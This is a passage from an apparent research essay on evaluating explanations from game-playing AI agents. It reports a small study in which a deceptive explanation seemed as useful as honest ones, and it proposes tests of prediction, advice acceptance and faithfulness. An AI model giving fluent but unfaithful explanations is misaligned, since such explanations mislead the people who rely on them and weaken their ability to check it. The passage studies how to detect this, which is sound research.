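Respondents found the deceptive explanation about as useful as the honest ones that combined both kinds of information, and much more useful than honest statistics. The researchers suspect that its length made it seem complete and distracted people from checking it. Another likely reason is that 17 of the 22 respondents were new to SameGame and may not have known which features of a board are good. Eighteen were experts in AI, so AI expertise evidently doesn't protect people. The study was small, used only one deceptive example, and showed each explanation type with a different board, so the exact differences don't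 mean much. It also measured how useful people found the explanations and didn't directly measure trust.

A defender of Zerilli could reply that an explanation doesn't need to be faithful if it predicts what the agent will do. But user ratings measure neither faithfulness nor predictive accuracy, so both sides have reason to want better tests.

One such test is to show people the program's explanations for some positions and then ask them to predict its moves in new ones. A second group sees the same positions without the explanations and makes the same predictions. If the first group doesn't predict better, they learned nothing about the agent's play from the explanations, even if they liked reading them.

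Researchers can also measure whether people accept the agent's good advice and reject its bad advice. Suppose an agent gives good advice in 80 cases and bad advice in 20. With fluent explanations, users accept 90% of the good advice and 80% of the bad. With plainer explanations that include a warning when the search has little evidence, they accept 80% of the good advice and 30% of the bad.

| | Advice accepted | Correct decisions |
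|---|---|---|
| Fluent explanations | 88 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Plain explanations | 70 of 100 | 78 of 100 |

Fluent explanations would score higher in a survey of trust, although people decide slightly better with the plain ones. To measure how well people decide, researchers have to include enough cases in which the agent is wrong. They could use positions with large rings of stones for Go programs, and puzzles whose solutions the network computes and then discards for a chess network without search.

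These experiments show whether an explanation helps people, but an unfaithful explanation could also help them. To test faithfulness, researchers have to change the supposed reason and see whether the agent's choice changes too. For example, they could remove a stone that is said to break a ladder.

Researchers can run an even simpler check on a language model that answers from a recorded search. They swap the statistics of two moves in the record and ask the same question again. If the language model still gives the old reasons, it did not take them from the search.
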